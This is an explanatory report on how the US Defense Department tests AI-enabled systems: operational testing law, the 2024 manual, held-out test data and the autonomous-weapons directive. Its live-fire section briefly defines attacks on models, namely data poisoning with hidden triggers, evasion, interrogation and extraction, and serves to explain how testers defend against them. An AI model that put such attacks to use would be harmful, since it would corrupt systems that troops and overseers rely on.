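# How the US Defense Department tests and evaluates AI-enabled systems

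## How does the Pentagon test new systems, and why is machine learning hard to fit in?

Test and evaluation is the part of military procurement in which people measure what a new weapon, vehicle or piece of software can do before troops depend on it. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in many of its own documents since September 2025) divides this work among several organisations. People who neither built the system nor manage its purchase traditionally run the most realistic tests. This approach was developed for aircraft, missiles and hand-written software. Since about 2023 the department's test offices have been adapting it to AI-enabled systems, which run wholly or partly on artificial intelligence and include the hardware, other software and people around the AI model. Most of the difficulty comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's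 behaviour to example data instead of writing the rules themselves.

### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing happens while the design can still change. It is meant to find faults early, when a redesign is affordable, and to check the system against its specifications. The contractor that builds the system tests it first. The program office, the government team that buys the system under a program manager, then runs its own tests. In the Pentagon, an office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (the developmental test office) works for the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets policy for the later stages of testing, that under secretary picks the programs whose developmental testing needs central supervision and approves the developmental test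 strategy for one class of the largest programs. For the others, the under secretary sends an independent analysis of the test data to the official who decides whether the program moves on.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the chief of the service rather than through the program office. The agency plans the test, runs it with trained operators on equipment that matches what the factory will deliver, and writes the evaluation.

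An early operational assessment may consist only of an analysis of documents and first test data, while later assessments use pre-production equipment. The main test is the initial operational test and evaluation, a dedicated field test before full production. Follow-on tests come later, when the system, its mission or the threat changes. For systems that evolve quickly, the instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing, and it gives AI-enabled systems as an example.

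Congress wrote live fire testing into law in 1986. Under section 4172 of the U.S. Code, testers fire the munitions that an enemy would probably use at a vehicle or weapon platform loaded with its normal fuel and explosives, mainly to learn what would happen to the people inside. They test a missile or munition by firing it at realistic targets. The program manager names the organisations that do this work. The Secretary of Defense may waive the full test after certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The 2024 instruction extends live fire testing to cyberattack, jamming and directed energy, so even a system without armour may have to undergo it.

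The verdicts of all this testing use four terms, which the Department of Defense defines in the instruction's glossary:

- *Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions against enemy interference, amid crowded airwaves and within legal limits on where it may operate.
- *Operational suitability* is the degree to which the armed forces can place the system in the field and keep it going there. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, staffing and supply.
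- *Survivability* is the degree to which the system and its users can live through an attack and resume the mission.
- *Lethality* is the degree to which an offensive weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade what the target needs for its own mission.

Effectiveness therefore describes how well a unit performs with the system. A sensor can meet every numerical requirement in its contract and still be judged ineffective because the crew cannot use its output in time.

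The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) issues guidance and best practices on testing AI and works with the other test offices on common tools. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) supervises operational and live fire testing across the department. The Director chooses which programs go on a published oversight list and reviews and reports on their testing.

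### What Congress requires

According to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), Congress established the post of Director in 1983. The terms of the post suggest that Congress worried that officials who develop and buy weapons might soften test reports, since they have an interest in seeing those weapons enter production. Section 139 of Title 10 makes the Director independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The President appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent, without regard to political affiliation, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director may report directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval and may see any record that the job requires. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, and so never has to evaluate his or her own work.

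A major weapon program starts with low-rate initial production, which the U.S. Code limits to the minimum quantity needed to supply test articles, set up a production base and allow an orderly increase in production. To go beyond that, the program must complete a fixed sequence of steps under Section 4171. The Director first approves the operational test plan, including its funding, in writing. After the initial operational test, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The defense committees of Congress must receive this report, with the same content that the Secretary saw, before the department makes its final decision. The section does not require a favourable report, so the department may go into full production after a bad one. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations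 or program documents does not count as the operational test.

Employees of the company whose system is being tested may not take part in the operational test of a major program, except in roles that the department plans for them in combat, such as maintenance. A company that helped develop, produce or test the system may not help set the criteria for data collection and evaluation, unless its only role was testing for the government. The Director may hire such a company for advice on the test only with a written waiver, which the department's Inspector General reviews.

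Congress loosened this scheme on 18 December 2025, in the same year that the Pentagon cut the operational test office's staff. Section 218 of that year's defense authorisation act creates an alternative pathway, according to the unofficial copy of the code in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. Programs on this pathway need no test master plan or initial operational test. Instead, each military department runs a single strategy for developmental and operational testing, with continuous data collection. The Director keeps unrestricted access to the raw data and still gives an independent evaluation, but may not demand a particular test plan or approve one in advance.

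The pathway covers programs that the Secretary designates and any program "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the date of the act. On a plain reading, a new program to buy AI software has no statutory duty to pass an initial operational test. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, cautions that the act's overall impact will depend on the department's follow-through.

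According to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the same act now requires the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, and the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Director's new duty is in some tension with the independence that section 139 still guarantees.

### Independent verification and validation

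Software engineers have their own tradition of outside checking, called independent verification and validation, or IV&V. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) gives the usual definitions. Verification establishes that the software corresponds to what somebody specified. Validation establishes that it meets the operational goals. (The Pentagon's 2024 instruction defines both words more narrowly, for the models and simulations that testers use.)

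The standard reference on independence is IEEE 1012, from the engineers' professional association. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises it, the standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and work counts as IV&V when the organisation doing it has all three. The National Research Council spells out what each means in practice:

- *Technical independence*: the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a compiler or a simulator with the developer, they test that tool separately, because a common tool can hide errors from both teams.
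- *Managerial independence*: the checkers belong to an organisation outside both the contractor and the program office, and decide for themselves what to examine, by which methods and when.
- *Financial independence*: somebody outside the contractor and the program controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can stop an unwelcome inquiry by moving the money.

A checker can have one kind of independence without another. In the Shuttle program, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center answered to the centre's director, outside the program's chain of command, but drew part of its money for IV&V from the program. The Navy's Trident submarine program came closer to full independence, with one naval laboratory writing the software and a separate one checking it. The Air Force told the Council, however, that the further the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings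 took to reach the people who could act on them.

Operational testing does well on the first two parts of this standard, because the test agency is outside the program office and the law keeps the contractor's staff away. Funding is the weak point because section 4171 charges the cost of the test to the funds of the system under test, and the program manager has to provide the resources. The Director's written approval of the planned funding partly offsets this for programs that require such approval.

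The larger difference is that IV&V covers more and starts earlier. Operational testing is close to validation, in that soldiers use the finished system on a realistic mission and testers judge whether the mission succeeds. IV&V also covers the requirements, the design and the code. NASA's *SWE-141*, the entry on IV&V in the agency's software handbook, has it begin no later than the review of system requirements and continue through maintenance. By the time of an initial operational test, the design is settled and a serious fault costs far more to correct. To narrow this gap, the 2024 instruction has the operational test agencies observe contractor and developmental tests and reuse suitable data from them.

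### A component learned from data

Suppose a contractor has to supply a model that finds vehicles in drone images. Its engineers gather 50,000 aerial images, and people draw a box around every vehicle. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first boxes are useless. A training program measures the error between the network's boxes and the ones people drew, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many passes through the images, the error is small. The engineers check the model on images they kept out of training, then freeze the weights and install it.

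For each new image, the network outputs a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. It does this without any human-written rule for what a vehicle looks like. The software shows an analyst only the boxes that score above some threshold, say 0.6. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed vehicles but more false alarms from sheds and boulders.

Conventional testing makes four assumptions that do not hold for machine learning models: that a written specification describes the system's behaviour, that reviewers can inspect its logic, that the system stays fixed, and that test results carry over to similar conditions.

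A specification for an altitude alarm can state the height at which the alarm must sound. Nobody can define "vehicle" that way in pixels, so the labelled images serve as the specification, including whatever the labellers decided about burnt-out trucks, trailers and tanks under netting. The contract can still require, for example, that the model find 90 per cent of the vehicles in a set of test images. But *Executable Specifications as First-Class Independent Verification and Validation Artifacts* (2026), a paper on checking quantum and machine-learning software, warns that a checkable condition can still encode the wrong behaviour. A model could reach 90 per cent by finding every parked car while missing the few missile launchers.

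Inspection fails because the vehicle finder's behaviour can't be traced to its code. A reviewer of ordinary software traces a requirement to the design and then to lines of code. The vehicle finder's code is short and much like that of any other network. Its behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight stands for a wheel or a gun barrel. Engineers saw this problem well before the Pentagon wrote its manuals. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review for the car industry, cites a NASA-funded book from 2010 which concluded that verification and validation must evolve to handle neural networks. The approaches listed there include scrutinising the training data and monitoring the network in use, neither of which requires interpreting the weights. Progress in defence was slow. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for military and intelligence missions, found "very little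 current research" on applying such techniques to neural networks.

A machine learning system also changes during development. If the model does badly in snow, the engineers add snow images and train it again, which can shift every weight. With a patch to ordinary software, a reviewer can find the changed lines and often bound their effect. A retrained network may improve in snow but get worse in forests, where it had already passed. The 2024 instruction directs testers to review earlier data that later software changes may have affected, but after retraining it is hard to say which earlier results still hold. Even if the weights are frozen, the inputs can change when the enemy repaints its trucks or the air force buys a new camera. Testers call a change in input data or performance after fielding *drift*.

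Testers who find that a radio works at 10 and at 30 kilometres can usually assume it works at 20, because the physics is smooth. They can't assume that a neural network that works on two kinds of image will also work on images in between. A network trained to draw boxes around vehicles may have learned to rely on the shadows beside them, and nobody would know until the first overcast day. Ordinary software can also fail abruptly on an odd input, but a reviewer can at least search the code for the branch responsible. *Executable Specifications as First-Class Independent Verification and Validation Artifacts* states that a passed check supports conformance only within the scope explored, and that limit applies fully to learned components.

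These problems affect verification most, because it needs both the specification and the readable logic. Operational testing has never depended much on either, since testers can see whether a crew with the drone finds the column of trucks. But a field test covers only one version of the model in a few places and a few kinds of weather, and its results are firm only for that version and those conditions.

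Organisational independence is also worth less than it was. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed in correlated ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* extends the point to learned models, arguing that two organisations that are independent on all three counts will have the same blind spots if they train on the same public data. Both works concern AI that writes or tests software, but the argument also applies to the vehicle finder. Testers who take their images from the developer's sources may repeat the developer's omissions, even if the two chains of command are separate.

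### Guidance and law, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Issued by | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2020 | Department of Defense | DoD Instruction 5000.89, on test and evaluation |
| 5 May 2021 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Memorandum "Creating Data Advantage" |
| 27 June 2023 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy |
| 9 December 2024 | Operational test office | DoD Instruction 5000.98, on operational and live fire testing |
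| 9 December 2024 | Department of Defense | DoD Manual 5000.101, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (listed in the instruction as 5000.97) |
| 18 December 2025 | Congress | Section 218, on the alternative test pathway |
| 16 June 2026 (deadline) | Secretary of Defense | Guidance to implement section 218 |

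## What does the 2024 manual require of operational testers?

The operational test office wrote *DoD Manual 5000.101* and its parent, Instruction 5000.98, which both took effect on 9 December 2024. The instruction sets the steps of operational and live fire testing for every kind of system, and the manual adds duties at most of those steps for systems that contain AI. A drone with a vehicle-finding model therefore goes through the ordinary operational test instead of getting a separate AI certificate. The manual requires more documents before the test, more kinds of attack during it, and more checking after the drone is fielded.

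### Setting the level of testing

Work on the test begins at the start of the program. The program manager forms a test team of operational and developmental testers, users, intelligence staff and others. For an AI-enabled system, the team must include experts in AI, learning models and the related data. The team must meet early because it helps shape the contract, which determines how much of the developer's data and model the testers will later see.

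The team then makes two assessments defined in the parent instruction. The *risk-based level of testing* determines how much independent testing the program needs, given the decision ahead and the data from earlier tests and simulations. For the *mission-based risk assessment*, the team starts from the unit's missions and works out which functions they depend on, which components perform those functions, and what enemy action could do to those components.

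If the vehicle finder only sorts images for an analyst who looks at all of them, a missed truck causes some delay. If the drone transmits only the images in which the model has found something, the analyst never sees a missed truck, and the same model needs far more independent testing. Neither document contains a formula or a numbered scale for deciding how much testing is needed. The team has to defend the scope it chooses, and it updates the mission assessment when the design, the environment or the threat changes.

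### What the test strategy must contain

The assessments feed into the test strategy, the document in which the program manager and the test team agree on objectives, methods, schedule and resources. An AI-enabled system will probably contain several models, each with its own training data, so the strategy has to consider each model and the combined effect of all of them. The Department of Defense lists eleven requirements for the strategy and uses the word "must" for all of them.

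| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk basis | The results of the two risk assessments, which inform the whole strategy |
| Data cards | A document for each dataset, covering where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, its intended use and its security |
| Test data process | How the program will build and maintain the test dataset it shares with the developer and the independent one it withholds |
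| Model cards | A short document for each model, covering its intended use, its limitations and its measured performance under relevant conditions |
| Model metrics | Accuracy, precision, recall or similar measures, and how the team will derive further ones for the mission |
| Simulation | The simulations that will support the tests, especially for rare and dangerous conditions, and how the team will check them |
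| Human-machine teaming strategy | How testers will evaluate operators and system working together |
| Ethical principles | Evidence that the system meets the department's five AI principles in its intended mission |
| Measures to repeat | The measures of effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality that testers must re-evaluate after fielding, as sensors, data feeds and threats change |
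| Safety strategy | How testers will assess safety concerns in the critical functions that AI performs |
| Monitoring plan | How the program will notice changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing |

Of the three named metrics, precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, recall is the share of real targets that it finds, and accuracy is the share of all its classifications that are correct. If a set of images contains 200 vehicles and the model draws 225 boxes, 180 of them correct, its precision is 80 per cent (180 of 225) and its recall is 90 per cent (180 of 200). Accuracy can mislead badly when the target is rare. If 20 images in 1,000 show a missile launcher, a model that never reports one is 98 per cent accurate but has a recall of zero. This is why the requirement to derive further metrics for the mission matters.

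The five ethical principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some are easier to test than others. *Reliable* means that the system has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them. *Governable* includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a fielded system that shows unintended behaviour, and a tester can try out that ability. *Responsible* mostly concerns the judgement and care of the department's personnel.

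For programs on the oversight list, the Director of the operational test office must approve the strategy and each test plan before operational or live fire testing begins. Under the parent instruction, a program can qualify for the list because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or because it provides a critical capability or a militarily significant change to an existing system. A cheap AI upgrade to an old aircraft can therefore qualify, but only if the Director considers the change important enough. Programs not on the list must still follow the manual, but their documents don't need the Director's approval, which would serve as a check on quality.

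The Director also approves exceptions and procedural deviations from the manual for systems on the list. The manual doesn't name anyone who can approve them for other systems, but it makes the under secretary for acquisition responsible for enforcing it in programs that need the under secretary's approval to move forward.

### Testing the model and testing the system

Testing over the life of an AI-enabled system must have three parts: a plan for managing and validating data, testing of the AI model, and testing of the model inside the complete system. Some model testing is therefore compulsory. The list of what it consists of, however, opens with the words "may include". Testers may:

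- test the model and its learning algorithm on their own, before anyone installs the model in the system;
- track the model's security, safety, bias and instability during training and testing, including under attack;
- link what the model can do to the requirements of the mission;
- have the developer repeat the training until the model reaches the required performance;
- enlarge the independent test dataset over time.

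Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because each run starts from different random weights. Test results for one model therefore don't automatically apply to the other, a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. The manual's text on standalone testing says that planning "will consider" this, but the sentence is in the optional list.

For the complete system, the corresponding list opens with "must include". Testers have to:

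- evaluate how the model interacts with other components, with its operators and with the system as a whole;
- use integrated, operational and live fire testing to measure the model's performance alongside its supporting components;
- run the trained model in the planned simulated or operational environment, and consider what compressing or converting the model has done to it;
- verify its behaviour with operational test cases;
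- evaluate the consequences of possible errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities;
- record emergent behaviour (patterns that nobody programmed) and bad results as the system learns from the data it works on.

A test of the model alone can miss the effects of compression, for example. The vehicle finder may have passed its tests on a large computer in the contractor's laboratory. To fit it into the drone, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which makes some of its outputs differ from those of the version tested.

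The stronger wording for the complete system reflects operational testing's focus on the whole unit. But a test team might fly the drone only thirty times in a field test, whereas it could run the model by itself on tens of thousands of images overnight. Running the model alone therefore makes it easier to find a fault that appears in one image in a thousand, which flight tests could easily miss. Because the manual leaves the particular model tests optional, its requirements are weakest for the tests that catch rare failures most easily. The compulsory metrics in the test strategy partly make up for this, since nobody can report a model's recall without running it on data. Developmental testers should also have done a good deal of model testing already.

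### From the test plan to the report

The operational test agency writes a plan for each test event that covers its purpose, schedule, location, resources, data requirements and limitations. For an AI-enabled system, the plan must also explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data, for instance whether they come from the same source and cover the same operating conditions. It must distinguish real data from synthetic (computer-generated) data and state when, how and how often the developer trains the model, including any training during the test.

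The manual thus allows a model to change during an operational test. If it does, the plan must identify the testing that follows each round of training, including regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether something that used to work has broken. The plan must also record the versions of the data and the model, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Without those records, a team that retrained the vehicle finder after the tenth flight could end up averaging the results of two different models.

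Programs on the oversight list send the final plan to the Director at least 30 calendar days before the test begins, unless all sides agree on another timetable. A readiness review follows. According to the Department of Defense, it covers earlier test results, the remaining technical risks, the safety certifications, the entry criteria in the test strategy, and practical matters such as funding and the exact configuration of the system. For AI, the manual also requires the test organisations to decide when to repeat the review, based on the mission risk assessment or on a significant disturbance in the program. A late retraining would be an obvious reason to repeat it, though the manual does not mention retraining specifically.

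During the test, the agency must use automation as far as possible for planning and for functional, regression, performance and security tests. Automation makes it practical to repeat thousands of checks every time the model changes. The agency must independently verify, validate and accredit any automated tool whose data supports its evaluation, so it can't simply accept the output of the developer's test software. It must also document unexpected outcomes, define the full range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and collect evidence and a rationale for its performance across that range.

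The usual rules for operational tests also apply. If the team can't carry out an approved plan in full, the Director must agree to the changes. If required data are lost or corrupted, the test counts as incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. After the test, the agency and the Director's staff each analyse the data independently. The agency's report must describe the test conditions, limitations, data, evaluation and recommended actions.

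The manual adds nothing specific to AI on analysis and reporting, and refers testers to the parent instruction and to *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024), on software testing. Readers of a report on a learned component need to know which version of the model the findings cover and how closely the test data resembled the training data. The manual requires that information in the test plan but has no matching requirement for the report.

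### Live fire testing of a model

For a model, the equivalent of firing at a vehicle is an attack on its data, its inputs or its secrets. Such tests must follow the parent instruction, the software manual and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), on survivability and lethality. They must include "counter-AI techniques", which the manual for AI leaves undefined, and four named kinds of attack:

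- *Data poisoning* is manipulation of the data used to train, validate or test a model, so that the model produces undesirable results. An enemy might plant wrongly labelled images in a public collection that the contractor uses.
- *Evasion* is deception of a model in use. The enemy changes what the sensor sees, perhaps with paint or netting, until the vehicle finder overlooks a truck or mistakes it for something else.
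- *Interrogation* means putting queries to a system in order to obtain information from it.
- *Extraction* has an oddly broad definition in the glossary: retrieving specific information or features from data by means of AI. In computer security the word usually refers to reconstructing a model, or recovering its training data, from its answers. Since the manual lists it among attacks, the security meaning is probably the intended one.

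Testers must also consider the larger attack surface of an AI-enabled system, meaning all the places where an enemy could interfere with its data, model or sensors while it is learning or in use.

Testers can easily include evasion in a field test by putting disguised trucks in front of the drone. Poisoning is much harder to test in the field because it happens during training, perhaps a year before the operational testers receive the system, and a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives the input the attacker chose. To learn how vulnerable a model is to poisoning, testers have to examine the data supply, or corrupt a copy of the data and train a new model on it. Both methods require access to the developer's data and training process. The manual requires live fire testing to include poisoning, but it does not specify how many attacks to try, how strong they should be, or what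 result would count as a failure.

### When must testers test again?

Testing has to keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding. The parent instruction makes the program manager responsible for developing a process, metrics and trigger criteria for new evaluations, in coordination with the testers. Its example triggers are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, including a change of mission. The manual also lists new sensors, data and data feeds, and a changing threat, as reasons to repeat measurements. It requires a maintenance plan with criteria for retesting and for reporting on performance after fielding.

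The instruction calls for clear and quantifiable criteria but sets no values, so each program must set its own. The team for the vehicle finder might decide to retest the model once a year, after every retraining, and whenever analysts reject more than a fifth of its detections in a month. That last criterion covers only false alarms. Nobody in the field has a list of all the vehicles that were there, so a fall in recall can go unnoticed. The manual partly addresses this by requiring testers to enable timely detection of data drift. A program can compare incoming images with the training images without knowing the right answers, and a marked difference is a warning even before anyone can show that performance has dropped.

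The test organisations must also support the monitoring and governance of the fielded system. The manual's examples are automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes problematic. Because these are only examples, the manual does not require every system to be able to revert to an earlier version. It gives stronger support for requiring a way to switch the system off, because the test strategy must demonstrate alignment with the governable principle, which includes the ability to deactivate a system.

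Reverting works best after a bad update. If retraining for snow has made the vehicle finder worse in forests, the unit can reinstall the previous version, and the old test results apply again as long as the rest of the drone is unchanged. Reverting does not help if the enemy has repainted its trucks, because the previous version was also trained on images of the old paint. The unit then needs the safer mode, such as one where an analyst checks every image, until a retrained model has passed its tests.

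Testers usually do such retesting in a follow-on operational test. The parent instruction exempts two routes from that test: the urgent capability pathway, for equipment that can reach troops in less than two years, and the middle tier, for rapid prototyping and fielding. An urgent program must instead plan an assessment after deployment. AI programs may well use these routes because they are faster. The trigger criteria would still apply, but meeting them would not require a follow-on test.

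### Which systems fall outside the manual?

The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, including secret programs and missile defence. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples, as the vehicle finder was. The Department of Defense calls this the most mature area for such tests. The manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", and the department intends to update it once test procedures for these have matured. The manual does not define "other advanced types", so a program manager has some room to argue about which systems the phrase covers.

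In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from the numerical reward it receives when they turn out well. It has no set of labelled right answers, so much of what the manual says about training, validation and independent test datasets hardly applies. A tester would instead need to examine the simulator, the reward and the situations in which the software practised.

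This exclusion most likely applies to autonomous systems that learned their actions by trial and error, though the manual doesn't name any. Examples would be an aircraft that learned to manoeuvre against simulated opponents, a ground vehicle that learned to drive across country, or a group of drones that learned to divide a search area among themselves. The manual still covers an autonomous boat that steers by hand-written rules and recognises other ships with a supervised model.

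The exclusion is harder to apply to systems that combine covered and excluded types of AI. If a drone recognises targets with a supervised model but flies by reinforcement learning, the manual may exclude only the flight software or the whole drone. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the manual applies to whole systems that incorporate AI but excludes types of AI. Even under that reading, the flight software would have no AI-specific test procedure.

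An excluded system must still undergo operational testing because the parent instruction has no such exclusion. Testers have to judge whether a unit with that drone can carry out its mission, but the manual's requirements for model cards, attacks on the model and retraining records don't apply unless the program chooses to adopt them.

The manual's exclusion of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is hard to reconcile with a later paragraph. That paragraph requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as data poisoning and hallucinations. The glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is a typical fault of language models, and the manual does not cover those. A vehicle finder can draw a box around an empty field, but this is a false positive,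 which its precision score already counts. The reference to hallucinations may be left over from a draft with a wider scope, or the drafters may have been thinking of systems in which a generative model works beside a supervised one. Either way, the reference does not provide a procedure for testing generative models, for which the department has had to write separate guidance.

### What DoD Directive 3000.09 adds for weapons

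Weapons with autonomous functions must also comply with the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. Its scope depends on what the weapon does rather than on how its software learned, which makes it especially relevant to weapons that use reinforcement learning.

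It first adds to what the tests have to establish. In Gallego (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, describes the directive as the department's core policy in this field. According to the letter, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the procedures ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, let people terminate their use and withstand enemy manipulation. A supervised model that recognises targets accurately could still fail on any of the last three points.

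The directive also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the department deploys it, though some categories of weapon are exempt. These reviews are in addition to ordinary testing and approval. Test agencies have no say in the first review, which happens before the program has built anything to test. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the 2023 edition added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to coordinate them, but imposed no major new limits on development. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told the publication that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

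A test plan written under the manual must also satisfy the directive whenever the directive applies. Whether it applies can be disputed for software that analyses sensor data and proposes targets but does not fire weapons itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should update its definition to treat the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller correction, arguing that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The definition matters to testers because a targeting program outside it needs no senior review, though the program still falls under the manual if it uses supervised learning.

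### Are the manual and the directive still in force?

The 2024 manual is probably still current. In March 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page on the website of DOT&E, the operational test office, still presented the instruction and its five manuals as current policy. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed the instruction with its original date and showed no replacement. There is no later public evidence of its status, so a revision between July and October 2026 is possible.

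A revision is planned. DOT&E announced in its *2025 Annual Report*, which went to Congress on 16 March 2026, that it would "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals" to fit the Secretary's new acquisition strategy. A week later, the office reported that Amy Henninger, who inherited that task, had been sworn in as Director. The overhaul could reduce or expand the role of testers. The acquisition strategy emphasises streamlined processes and less redundant testing, but the department has accepted a recommendation from the GAO, Congress's audit office, that testers contribute to a program's acquisition strategy from the start. As of March, the department planned to revise its test policies with the operational test office's help.

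The manual had already stopped binding some new programs before any rewrite. New software programs can take the alternative pathway of section 218, where the Director's approval is not required. The eleven requirements for the test strategy then apply only if the military department chooses to write them into its own strategy.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum also called on the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks to troops, allies and partners if the new edition compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.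 The update was still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. The manual requires test plans to satisfy the directive but does not repeat its contents, so a looser directive would lower the standard for testing autonomous weapons even if the manual did not change.

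## How do testers judge a model with data its developer has not seen?

When a developer reports that a model finds 90 per cent of vehicles, the figure usually comes from images the developer already had. Under the 2024 manual, testers therefore keep a set of data that the developer never receives. The Pentagon had used this method long before the manual. Its first department-wide "problem sets" for automatic target recognition (software that finds targets in sensor data) date from fiscal year 2001, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001). *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* describes how developers receive one portion of the data for development and another for testing their own work, while the government keeps a third for its assessment.

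### The four datasets

The Department of Defense distinguishes four datasets in the manual:

| Dataset | Who holds it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, with access for testers | Fitting the model's weights. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance. |
| Validation | The developer, with access for testers | Checking how well the model is learning and choosing the training settings |
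| Shared test | Developer and testers | Measuring what the model can do once training is complete, in the same way on both sides |
| Independent test | Testers, working with a "trusted agent" | Measuring operational performance on data the developer has never had |

Hyperparameters are training settings, such as the number of layers in the network or the size of each adjustment to the weights. The validation data comes from the same population as the training data, and the shared test data may too. If the developer's 50,000 images come from forty flights over one desert and a program splits them at random, neighbouring frames from the same flight will end up in the training, validation and test sets. A model that has memorised one car park can then score well on all three.

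The independent set may not contain any item from the other three. It must represent real operations, follow existing scenarios such as those of the defence planners, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and mix familiar kinds of example with new ones. The ban on shared items still allows near-identical ones, because two frames taken a second apart count as different items. Testers would do better to separate the sets by flight, place and date.

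The developmental test office's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training data for testing, then dividing that portion between the developer and outside testers. This is cheap, but the test data contains only conditions that the developer has already sampled, so it could not by itself meet the manual's requirement for new examples. A developer who selects the test data has also had the chance to look at it, which is one reason to follow the guidebook's recommendation that testers help divide the data.

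### Why a score on shared data can mislead

Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the vehicle finder, and each would find 85 per cent of vehicles over the long run on similar images. If all are tested on the same set of images containing 800 vehicles, chance typically moves each score by about one percentage point either way. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average. A developer who picks that version and reports its score overstates its performance by about two points, even without meaning to deceive.

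The overstatement can grow if engineers look at the vehicles the model missed and adjust the training to catch them. The score then partly measures how well the engineers have tuned the model to those 800 vehicles. According to the manual, the shared set is meant for use after training is complete. But a developer who dislikes the result can still train the model again.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Testers run one frozen version of the vehicle finder on both test sets, with the same score threshold.

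| | Shared test set | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the images | 800 | 400 |
| Boxes drawn by the model | 750 | 350 |
| Correct boxes | 720 | 280 |
| False alarms | 30 | 70 |
| Missed vehicles | 80 | 120 |
| Precision (correct boxes ÷ all boxes) | 96% | 80% |
| Recall (correct boxes ÷ all vehicles) | 90% | 70% |

A 20-point drop in recall over 400 vehicles is too large to be chance, provided the images come from many separate scenes. It shows that the model's score on the shared set does not hold for the images the testers collected, but it does not show why. The developer may have tuned the model to the shared set, the testers may have chosen harder conditions, or the people who labelled the two sets may have disagreed about what counts as a vehicle.

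Mixing familiar and new examples helps testers tell these causes apart. Suppose 250 of the 400 vehicles are in desert scenes like those in the training data and 150 are in snow. If the model finds 225 in the desert and 55 in snow, its recall is 90 per cent in the desert and 37 per cent in snow. The score on the shared set was accurate for the desert, and the developer needs snow images. If the model finds 175 in the desert and 105 in snow, its recall is 70 per cent in both, so the weather is not the reason. Testers should suspect tuning, inconsistent labels, or near-copies of training images in the shared set.

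Neither set predicts performance in the field, because overall recall depends on how much snow the testers included and precision depends on how common vehicles are. If a real patrol covered the same amount of ground, with the same sheds and boulders, but passed a tenth as many vehicles, the model would draw about 28 correct boxes. It would still draw about 70 false ones, so precision would fall from 80 to 29 per cent.

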